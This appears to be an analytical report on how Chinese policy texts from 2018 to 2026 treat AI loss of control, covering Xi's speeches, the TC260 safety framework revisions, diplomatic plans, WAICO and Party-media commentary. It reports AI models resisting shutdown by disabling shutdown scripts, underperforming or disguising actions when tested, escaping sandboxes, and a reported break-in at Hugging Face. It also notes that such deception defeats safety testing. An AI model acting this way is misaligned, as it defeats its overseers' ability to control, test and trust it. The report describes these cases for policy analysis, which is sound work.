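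Xi's language on monitoring then entered China's five-year plan of March 2026. The plan provides for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", as reported in The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The system is to include safety monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that this closely follows Xi's remarks of April 2025. The previous plan only briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology.

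Wang, the analyst of Party language, considers this kind of repetition meaningful. A leader used a set phrase, and eleven months later it appeared almost unchanged in one of China's most authoritative documents. Toner was right that the 2025 readout contained little about new technology, but its paragraph on risk committed the bureaucracy to preparing for AI emergencies, though which emergencies remained vague.

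### What Xi added in Shanghai

On July 17, 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China was also launching a new international AI organisation. In his speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), he offered the world four recommendations. The second, to take risk seriously and keep AI safe and controllable, contains the phrase on human control. The phrase on loss of control comes near the end of the speech.

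| Date | Key words | Plain translation | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 安全、可靠、可控 | Safe, reliable and controllable | The starting point |
| April 2023 | 重视防范风险 | Pay attention to preventing risks | A warning about risk beside a call for general AI |
| July 2024 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | Establish a system for supervising AI safety | A commitment to build something |
| April 2025 | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | A system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies | The functions of that system |
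| July 2026 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | Ensure that AI always remains under human control | Human beings named as the ones in control |
| July 2026 | 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly measures against loss of control must be improved | The failure itself named |

Xi repeated the three functions from 2025 in the same order and put laws and regulations before them. He distinguished "inherent" from "derivative" AI risks, as TC260 does. He then listed preventing abuse and malicious use separately from human control, so he wasn't talking only about criminals. His phrase applies to AI in general, whereas his 2024 agreement with Biden covered only nuclear weapons.

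The word 失控 ("loss of control") is the more striking addition because it names what happens when control fails, while "controllable" describes a quality that AI should have. Xi used it in a sentence arguing that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their safeguards, in effect admitting that safeguards can fall behind. He did not suggest slowing the technology down to let them catch up, nor did he describe how AI might get out of control.

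He was also speaking to a different audience. In 2025 Xi addressed the Politburo as head of the Party and was in effect giving instructions to Chinese officials. In Shanghai he spoke as China's president to foreign guests, and both new phrases appear in passages about what all countries should do. When he turned to China's own policy, he went back to "safe, reliable and controllable" and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Chinese officials will still study every line, but he gave them no new task or deadline on safety or control. His new commitments for the next five years were to help other countries, for instance with 5,000 places on AI training courses.

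Some of the wording became weaker, though. The "risks and challenges never encountered before" of 2025 became "governance challenges". The recommendation on risk ends with a complaint, presumably aimed at Washington's chip controls, about countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

Leaving aside greetings and thanks, about three of the speech's 15 paragraphs are mainly about safety or control. That is a larger share than in 2025, when it was one in eight, but the comparison is rough because the 2025 text is a summary, not a full speech. The rest are about growth, open-source AI, cultural diversity, help for poorer countries and China's achievements.

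Xi was almost certainly not reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not reveal that its models were responsible until four days after the speech.

### An older formula and its official explanation

Xi's wording on human control was almost five years old when he used it. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology used the same words, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control"), in its ethics norms for AI in September 2021. The committee explained them better than Xi did, saying that people should be free to refuse an AI service and, at any time, to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system from running. The last of these is close to researchers' worry that a system might resist shutdown.

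China's diplomats repeated the formula in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched. In Shanghai, Xi was therefore repeating a phrase that specialists had written and officials had approved long before. The language on monitoring may have a similar history, since Wagner and Zhou wrote in the DigiChina forum that the 2021 norms refer to comparable mechanisms. The two phrases show that ideas about AI safety can pass from an expert committee to the country's leader, but neither is good evidence that the top leadership suddenly changed its mind.

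Two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua published *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the recommendation about risk. It repeated both new phrases and warned against AI getting out of control and harming human well-being. But its examples of the dangers of machines that "think for themselves" were biased algorithms, people seeing only the information they already like, and the misuse of personal data. As proof that China was acting, it cited the amended Cybersecurity Law, rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethical standards, and it assured readers that safety was not meant to shackle AI. An official who relied on this commentary would learn that AI must never escape human control, but would look for bias and privacy violations.

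## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its 2025 revision

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's most detailed official account of how people might lose control of AI. TC260, a technical committee, published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The first two versions describe loss of control as a future risk. The third, from 2026, treats some of the behaviour behind it as already happening, including models resisting shutdown and breaking out of test environments. Companies do not have to follow any of the versions, and the standards based on them have been slow to cover loss of control.

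### A committee under the internet regulator

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, belongs to China's national standards administration. It writes technical standards, as NIST does in the United States, but it works under the CAC, which Sheehan and Singer describe as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

The CAC guided work on the framework. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting of the 2025 version, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. For the 2026 version, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

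The framework therefore shows what Chinese specialists could agree on and what the regulator was willing to publish, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks. English-language state media blur this difference by crediting the framework to "the Chinese government", as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) both do. Formally, the framework is a technical document from a standards body, and it ranks well below a law or a State Council policy.

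A company may still have good reason to follow the framework. In an interview about the 2026 version, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they deal with a company.

### The last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are flaws in the technology itself, such as biased training data, and half arise when people use it. Loss of control comes last, in a group of ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". The drafters gave it one sentence, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It covers five things that an AI might do:

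- acquire outside resources on its own
- copy itself
- become self-aware
- seek external power
- try to "seize control from humans"

The sentence describes loss of control rather than misuse, because it mentions no human attacker. The first two behaviours are concrete enough to test for. Self-awareness is less useful to test for, since a system could escape its operators without being conscious, and a conscious system might not try to escape. The sentence gives no reason why an AI would do any of these things, and it omits deception, which Biden had included in his definition of dual-use foundation models ten months earlier.

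TC260 had probably read that definition. The framework's item on weapons warns that AI could help people without expertise to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons of mass destruction, then describes cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. Biden's order gives the same two examples in the same sequence and in nearly the same words. Its third example, AI that evades human control through deception, is missing from the Chinese item, perhaps because TC260 thought its separate entry on uncontrollable AI covered it.

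A table at the end of version 1.0 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI, it lists only one, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety. TC260 prescribed the same measure for challenges to the social order. These controls would help a power company whose AI system went wrong, but would do little about a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory.

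Some of the framework's general proposals would do more. TC260 wanted China to register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, developers to test models in isolated sandboxes, and service providers to report safety incidents to the authorities. It also wanted users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to traditional methods after an accident. The registration proposal resembles Biden's reporting duty, but TC260 gave no threshold figure or date.

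### What changed in 2025

TC260 released version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. In the preface, the drafters said that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). They pointed to reasoning models and to small open-source models that had made AI much easier to deploy.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Inherent risks and risks from applications | The same two, plus "derivative" risks to society at large |
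| Place of loss of control | Last item under ethical risks | Among the derivative risks |
| Wording | "There is a risk" that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control | It "cannot be excluded" that AI will make a sudden leap in intelligence, do the same things and compete with people for control |
| Countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control and human control at critical stages |
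| Risk grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Three factors and five levels of risk |
| Principles | Four, none about loss of control | A new one on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |

The 2025 revision hardly changes the description of the danger. It lists the same behaviours in the same order and again leaves out deception, but it adds a trigger, a sudden leap in intelligence. This makes the scenario more remote, because it does not fit a series of ordinary models that each misbehave slightly more than the last. The wording "cannot be excluded" is also more guarded than the earlier "there is a risk". Someone who read only this passage might conclude that TC260 had become less worried.

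The rest of version 2.0 suggests the opposite. It adds preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles, which already included agile governance and international cooperation. The new principle's title also mentions trustworthy use, which could mean little more than reliable products. But according to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control.

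A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. Under it, developers should build a human control system into critical stages of AI systems, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". Some of that could be about ordinary automated decisions, such as a hospital's choice of treatment. The proposed countermeasures are more clearly about AI that has stopped following instructions. Sheehan and Singer quote a recommendation for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in "extreme situations".

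A circuit breaker stops a system automatically once it crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it immediately. Both work well when the system runs on its operator's computers and doesn't resist, but much less well against a model that has copied itself to other machines, which is the second behaviour on TC260's list.

Version 2.0 also introduced a system for grading risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the three grading factors as the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grades are meant to match safety measures to the danger, so that a translation app does not face the same demands as a system running a power grid.

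Two of these three factors, scale and setting, concern how people use an AI system, so a research prototype with no customers could receive a low grade on both, however intelligent it was. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether the grading would have caught such a case depends on how regulators combine the factors. TC260 left regulators to adapt the scheme to their own sectors.

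### Weapons knowledge and open models

The 2025 revision discusses misuse by terrorists at greater length than loss of control. TC260 explained that developers often train models on broad data that may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some models can also look up documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists could combine the model's knowledge with these documents to learn how to make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably absorb such knowledge during training.

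One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024. This would limit what a model knows but would not stop it from looking up the missing facts. The framework described this kind of misuse as a loss of control. Hong's commentary also grouped the two, listing AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour as the existential risks that had entered Chinese policy.

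The same revision also gave open-source models their first serious treatment. In version 1.0, TC260 encouraged developers to share AI technology under open-source terms and noted briefly that a flaw in one model can pass to others built on it. A year later, the revision added that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and it proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer rightly found this unsatisfying, because assessing a model does not let anyone recall it after thousands of people have downloaded it.

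Open models also weaken the new circuit breakers, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's computer. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes close to acknowledging this. It notes that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot repair every copy. The same passage criticises closed models because outsiders have difficulty checking their safety rules. The framework does not call for fewer open models, which Chinese companies have made a large part of their business.

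### A "major leap" in the official commentary

The CAC published a commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, on version 2.0. Wang called the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In his view, the main goal had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. He wrote that the framework protects a bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

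The commentary carries some weight because the regulator posted it on its own website, but it is an expert's signed opinion and it overstates the change. Version 1.0 had already told users in key sectors to keep AI under human control, and it described runaway AI in nearly the same terms. Wang is right that the subject became more prominent, moving from the end of a long list to a principle meant to guide the entire framework.

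Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, were more cautious. They thought the expert commentaries were useful evidence of how influential scholars read the text, but an imperfect guide to how regulators would apply it. They also asked whether TC260 had written the framework mainly for a foreign audience. Both early versions came with an official English translation, and the first was supposed to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. If the framework was mainly for foreign governments, the passages on human survival might be diplomacy.

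Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience was Chinese, because TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before China introduced a different AI initiative at the United Nations, and because the first version had led to work on domestic standards within four months. This is a good argument about the document as a whole. But the framework could give Chinese companies real instructions on labelling and data security and still include a paragraph on humanity's future partly for effect.

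The two analysts suggested that Chinese officials have a political reason to care about loss of control, because an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Communist Party's control. They still judged that China was giving more weight to development than to risk, both in what officials wrote and in what they did. The framework supports that judgement, since TC260 made innovation a priority in the first version and called it the "first priority" (第一要务) in the third.

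### From a future leap to reported cases

TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on September 14, 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week in Jinan. The new version no longer ties its concern to a future sudden leap in intelligence. Its preface says AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and improve on their own. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of the technology might go beyond what people can foresee and control.

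The biggest change in the 2025 revision is a new entry on models that behave unexpectedly. TC260 placed it among the technical flaws of models, next to invented facts and weak safeguards. According to the framework, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security to complete a task. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

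The entry adds deception, which the 2024 and 2025 lists omitted. It also explains why a model would behave this way, which the earlier versions did not. The model is trying to complete its task, as in other cases of specification gaming, and is not conscious or seeking power.

A box beside the entry describes three kinds of reported case. In the first, models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. In the second, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done. In the third, models broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and then entered real outside systems.

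The last description fits the Hugging Face break-in, though the box names no company. TC260 attributed the cases to industry reports, not its own results. But the Chinese standards body had put the break-in into official guidance by mid-September, less than eight weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its models' role.

Version 3.0 also separates loss of control from misuse more clearly than its predecessors. A section on cyberattacks has one item on people who use AI to attack and another on AI agents that start an attack while pursuing a legitimate task. Version 3.0 says such an agent could, in a severe case, cause large-scale security incidents without warning.

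This arrangement clears up some of the vagueness of 失控, the Chinese term for loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no Chinese-language definition of the term as applied to AI, and distinguished two meanings: a machine may stop working as its rules or users require, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. TC260 now treats misbehaving models as an existing technical flaw, and AI's escape from human control as a derivative risk that "may even" occur.

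The principles in Version 1.0 promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development, and calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Its principle on loss of control now specifically mentions AI agents and repeats Xi's wording on human control from his July speech. A separate framework for managing agent risks takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

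### What reached the standards and the tests

In January 2025, soon after the first framework, the Chinese standards body TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI noted that such plans included frontier risks, but the first standards to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content.

In 2024, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out in *AI Policy in China* that a draft standard from May of that year did not specify long-term risks, while TC260's new framework discussed them extensively. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final standards, China's first national ones on AI security, were finished in 2025 and covered only current harms. TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 did not explicitly address frontier risks either.

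China's binding rules had even less to do with loss of control. They dealt mainly with content, and Sheehan and Singer expected that to remain the priority after version 2.0. A model can pass a content test by refusing every banned question, but that doesn't show whether it would obey an order to shut down.

The risk grading may eventually change what regulators examine. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard. A year later, version 3.0 still included the grading principles as an appendix. By then, TC260 had also set up a working group on AI safety, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* listed an updated standards plan from that group as something to watch for.

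Work on loss of control advanced further in research and voluntary testing during 2026. TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report's proposed measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system, both of which would help against an agent that had stopped following instructions.

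The clearest test for loss of control comes from outside TC260. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its AI safety benchmark. The first version, from 2024, covered content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. According to Concordia AI, the new version adds "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. A state-backed tester can now measure some of the risks the framework describes, but the benchmark doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

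After version 2.0 came out, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority, because it considered a loss of control unlikely in the near term. The ranking, reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, is consistent with version 2.0, which also placed the danger in the future, but is harder to reconcile with the cases TC260 collected a year later.

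Officials conceded in September 2026 that their tests were incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, called for regular professional testing in three areas: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

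All three checks depend on a model behaving the same way in testing as it does in use. That is a reasonable assumption when the problem is contaminated data or a faulty component, but it fails for the models described in TC260's own box, which detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities.

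## China's diplomatic texts: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the new world organisation

TC260 wrote its framework mainly for Chinese companies and regulators. Chinese diplomats, writing for other governments, are much vaguer about how people might lose control of AI. They promised to keep AI under human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, left the promise out of the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and restored it at the Shanghai conference of July 2026. China also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai that month. Most of what the diplomats wrote over these three years is about access to AI rather than loss of control.

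### One clause in the 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The day before, Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Within a week, China's UN ambassador had asked for the text to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

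The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven proposals. Under the fifth, "R&D entities", meaning laboratories and companies, should make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. The human control clause applies to AI in general, since military AI and misuse by terrorists come up in a different proposal.

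The Initiative gives governments a smaller role, which is to promote a system for testing AI by risk level and to manage AI in tiers. It sets no deadline for any of this and makes no one responsible for checking that it happens.

The diplomats were more direct about trade. In the fourth proposal, China opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Beijing commonly uses the second phrase for American sanctions and export controls. In the same proposal, China asks countries to share AI technology under open-source terms.

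The text ends with its boldest idea, after a request to give developing countries a greater say. China supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution "to govern AI". Such an institution could in principle set rules for the laboratories that build the most powerful models, but the organisation China founded three years later has a much more modest purpose.

### The 2025 plan and its American counterpart

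Premier Li Qiang presented the Action Plan in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. On the same day he proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025).

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points and no clause on human control. "Controllability" appears in the introduction, next to safety, reliability and fairness. Safety is the main subject of only the tenth point, where the ministry calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, and more investment in making AI interpretable. All of these would help against a model that escaped its operators' control, but the only danger the ministry names, apart from data security risks, is people misusing AI.

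Dropping the clause does not seem to have been a change of policy. In November 2025 China submitted the older Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution on AI (China, 2025). The Global AI Governance Action Plan may have left the clause out simply because "controllability" seemed to cover the point.

Foreign observers compared the plan with the White House's AI Action Plan, released three days earlier. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy*, whose title understates the gap by a day, set China's "multilateral framework" beside the American strategy. The American standards body ANSI also noted the timing and saw a Chinese ambition to shape global AI governance as competition over technology intensified (ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025)).

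The American and Chinese plans can easily be read as opposites. The White House called its plan *Winning the Race* and used it mostly to give instructions to US agencies. In its own plan, Beijing appealed to "global solidarity", invited every country to take part, supported a UN scientific panel on AI, and offered poorer countries the prospect of shared data, joint laboratories and training. It also asked countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", an indirect complaint about chip controls.

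The dates are weaker evidence of a deliberate reply than they look. Trump's 180-day deadline for his advisers fell on July 22, and Shanghai holds its AI conference every year, so the two plans would probably have come out close together even if neither government had been watching the other.

The two plans are surprisingly similar on loss of control. Both governments wanted more research into how models work and better preparation for emergencies, and both encouraged open models. Neither named AI escaping human control as a danger. The White House said who should lead the research, whereas most of the Chinese proposals begin with "we need to". In July 2025, only the tone of the plans suggested that China was worried about runaway AI and America was not.

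### What the Shanghai conference added

The chair's statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference came out on July 17, the day of Xi's speech, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The seventh of its 15 points restores the 2023 clause in the same English words, "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026).

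In 2023 the clause required laboratories and companies to ensure human control, but in 2026 its subject is "we", which includes the governments at the conference. Otherwise the seventh point closely follows Xi's speech, though the English text does not include his phrase about preventing loss of control.

The next two points are newer. In the eighth, the conference asked the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", put guardrails on large language models and deploy frontier models safely. The statement describes a threat to computer networks and to infrastructure such as banks and power grids, but does not distinguish between a threat from a hacker and one from a model acting by itself.

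The ninth point is about AI agents, which "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries". People should also be able to trace what an agent has done and receive a warning when something goes wrong. This is the most practical passage on control in any of the diplomatic texts. With reliable tracing, Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose agents had broken into its systems that month.

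| | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Chair's statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability" | AI "always remains under human control"; boundaries for agents |
| Where it appears | Fifth of 11 proposals | Introduction | Seventh and ninth of 15 points |
| Who should act | Laboratories and companies | All parties | "We"; leading AI companies are asked to be prudent |
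| Open source | Share AI under open-source terms | Build cross-border communities, with safety guidelines | Develop it "in a responsible manner" and respect companies' choices |
| Export controls | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | Remove "technology barriers" | Keep supply chains stable and competition fair |
| Developing countries | More say, and help to close the gap | Infrastructure, training, joint laboratories | Help based on their "real needs" |

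The 2026 statement devotes more of its text to risk than the 2025 plan does. Four of the statement's 15 points are mainly about security or misuse, compared with one of the plan's 13. Its complaints about trade are milder, and its support for open source is more guarded. But Xi's complaint about national security in his speech that day suggests that Beijing had not dropped the subject of trade.

A chair's statement is also a weak kind of document, because the host publishes it and nobody has to sign. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but attending did not commit them to anything. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, but the governments named on it had agreed to the wording.

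The conference also produced an action plan on cooperation and development and another on ethics. The development plan appears to be the one that China's economic planning agency and other departments issued on July 17. According to *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026), it covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, and aims to help close the gap between countries in access to AI.

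A week later China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group to which the United States also belongs. The forum produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). According to the Chinese version (APEC, 2026), members encouraged "security-first" development of AI, but the paragraph on safe development does not mention human control. Elsewhere members praised market-oriented policies and supported open-source models with strong safeguards. Perhaps Washington resisted the human-control clause, or Beijing never proposed it. Either way, China did not insist on including it in the paragraph on safe development, where it would have fitted best.

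### What the new organisation can do

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China on July 16, 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and global governance and guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

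Three days later Xinhua reported what WAICO would do:

- help developing countries build up their AI skills and get access to the technology, as its priority
- match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage joint open-source projects
- support the UN's role and its development goals

Loss of control is not on the list. Xinhua added that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. Countries that plan to impose strict rules on each other don't usually advertise the arrangement this way, although a government could argue that rules against runaway AI are necessary and therefore allowed.

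WAICO could most plausibly reduce the risk through technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mainly former Soviet states, lists harmonising standards among WAICO's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open source. Members could agree, for instance, that an operator must always be able to switch off an AI agent, or that companies must report an agent's escape in a common format. Neither Xinhua nor the RCC mentions any power to inspect a laboratory, demand test results or hold back a model.

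If a model from a company in one member country copied itself to data centres in another, the second country would have to find and remove the copies using its own experts and laws. WAICO might put the two governments in touch, and might already have trained some of the people doing the work. The chair's statement mentions global "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms", but in a point about terrorists and organised crime.

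The WAICO agreement has a firmer legal basis than the other texts. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify it on November 6, making China the first country to do so, less than four months after the signing. The speed shows that Beijing wants the organisation to exist, but it is weak evidence that Beijing takes runaway AI seriously, given what the organisation is for. Asked about the ratification three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would push to get WAICO operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Xinhua).

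### Who has joined and who has not

In July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the Asian countries, and Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* also lists South Africa as a signatory.

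Eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, Guo counted 38 founding members.

Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that no major Western democracy was among the original 29. The United States had ruled out this kind of arrangement well before the signing. At a summit in Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

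China and the United States have the companies that build the most capable models, but only China belongs to WAICO. The organisation has no way to influence OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It might have some influence over Chinese developers if Beijing allowed it. Many members are likely to use Chinese models because they are cheap and open, so a shared rule on switching off agents would matter to them even if no American company followed it.

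### An appeal to developing countries

A sceptic could say that all of this is diplomacy aimed at the Global South, with references to human control added to make it sound responsible, and much of the record supports that view. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO in June as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The closing paragraph of the chair's statement gives WAICO's aim as bridging the "AI divide" by helping those countries develop AI faster. The Chinese scholar Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, welcomed the passages on guardrails and agents but found that the statement particularly emphasised inclusive development and capacity building.

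The members seem to have understood the offer the same way. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation (Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026)). It mentioned WAICO's aim of making AI safe only when repeating the official purpose. In September Pakistan told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. But Pakistan's foreign minister also called keeping human judgment and control over AI the top priority, so a developing country can want both access to AI and human control over it.

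The passages on frontier models and agents fit the sceptic's account less well. A country short of chips or electricity gains little from a request that the world's leading laboratories be prudent. It might welcome criticism of American companies, but the request applies equally to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and limits on what agents may do would affect Chinese companies trying to sell them. If Beijing had wanted only to please poorer countries, it could have left these passages out.

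The 2025 plan offered developing countries infrastructure, training and open technology but didn't mention human control, and 29 countries later signed up to the organisation that Li proposed on the day of the plan's release. Beijing evidently didn't need a clause on human control to attract them. So although the wish to win over developing countries explains most of what is in these texts, it doesn't explain why Chinese officials put human control back in 2026 and added limits on agents.

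## Warnings in Chinese Party media in 2026

In 2026, writers in China's Party media were much blunter than the country's diplomats about AI escaping human control. In January a researcher told the People's Daily that superintelligence could lead humanity into irreversible danger. In July a commentator on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, treated the Hugging Face break-in as a case of AI out of control. In November the journal itself printed the most authoritative of the three pieces, an essay that included a sentence on threats to human survival but called for less action than the other two.

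### A researcher in the People's Daily

The People's Daily, the newspaper of the CCP Central Committee, ran the January interview on page 7. Peng Fei, one of its commentators, interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Peng asked why superintelligence worried so many people around the world and why, since October 2025, scientists, politicians and business figures had been signing an international call to hold off on it.

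Zeng described artificial general intelligence as a tool that approaches or matches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something that would surpass people in every respect and almost be a form of life. He expected superintelligence to become conscious, and thought people would find it hard to understand and even harder to control. His prediction about consciousness is speculative, but he also had evidence from existing models. Researchers had found that leading language models used deception to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and hid misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested.

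Zeng saw the core risk as 对齐失败和失控, "alignment failure and loss of control". If the goals of a superintelligence differ even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Models also learn from the internet, which is full of bad human behaviour. Developers currently rely on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. Zeng doubted that this would work on a superintelligence. He hoped that such a system would develop its own empathy and moral intuition, but he didn't explain how anyone would build these traits or check that they were genuine.

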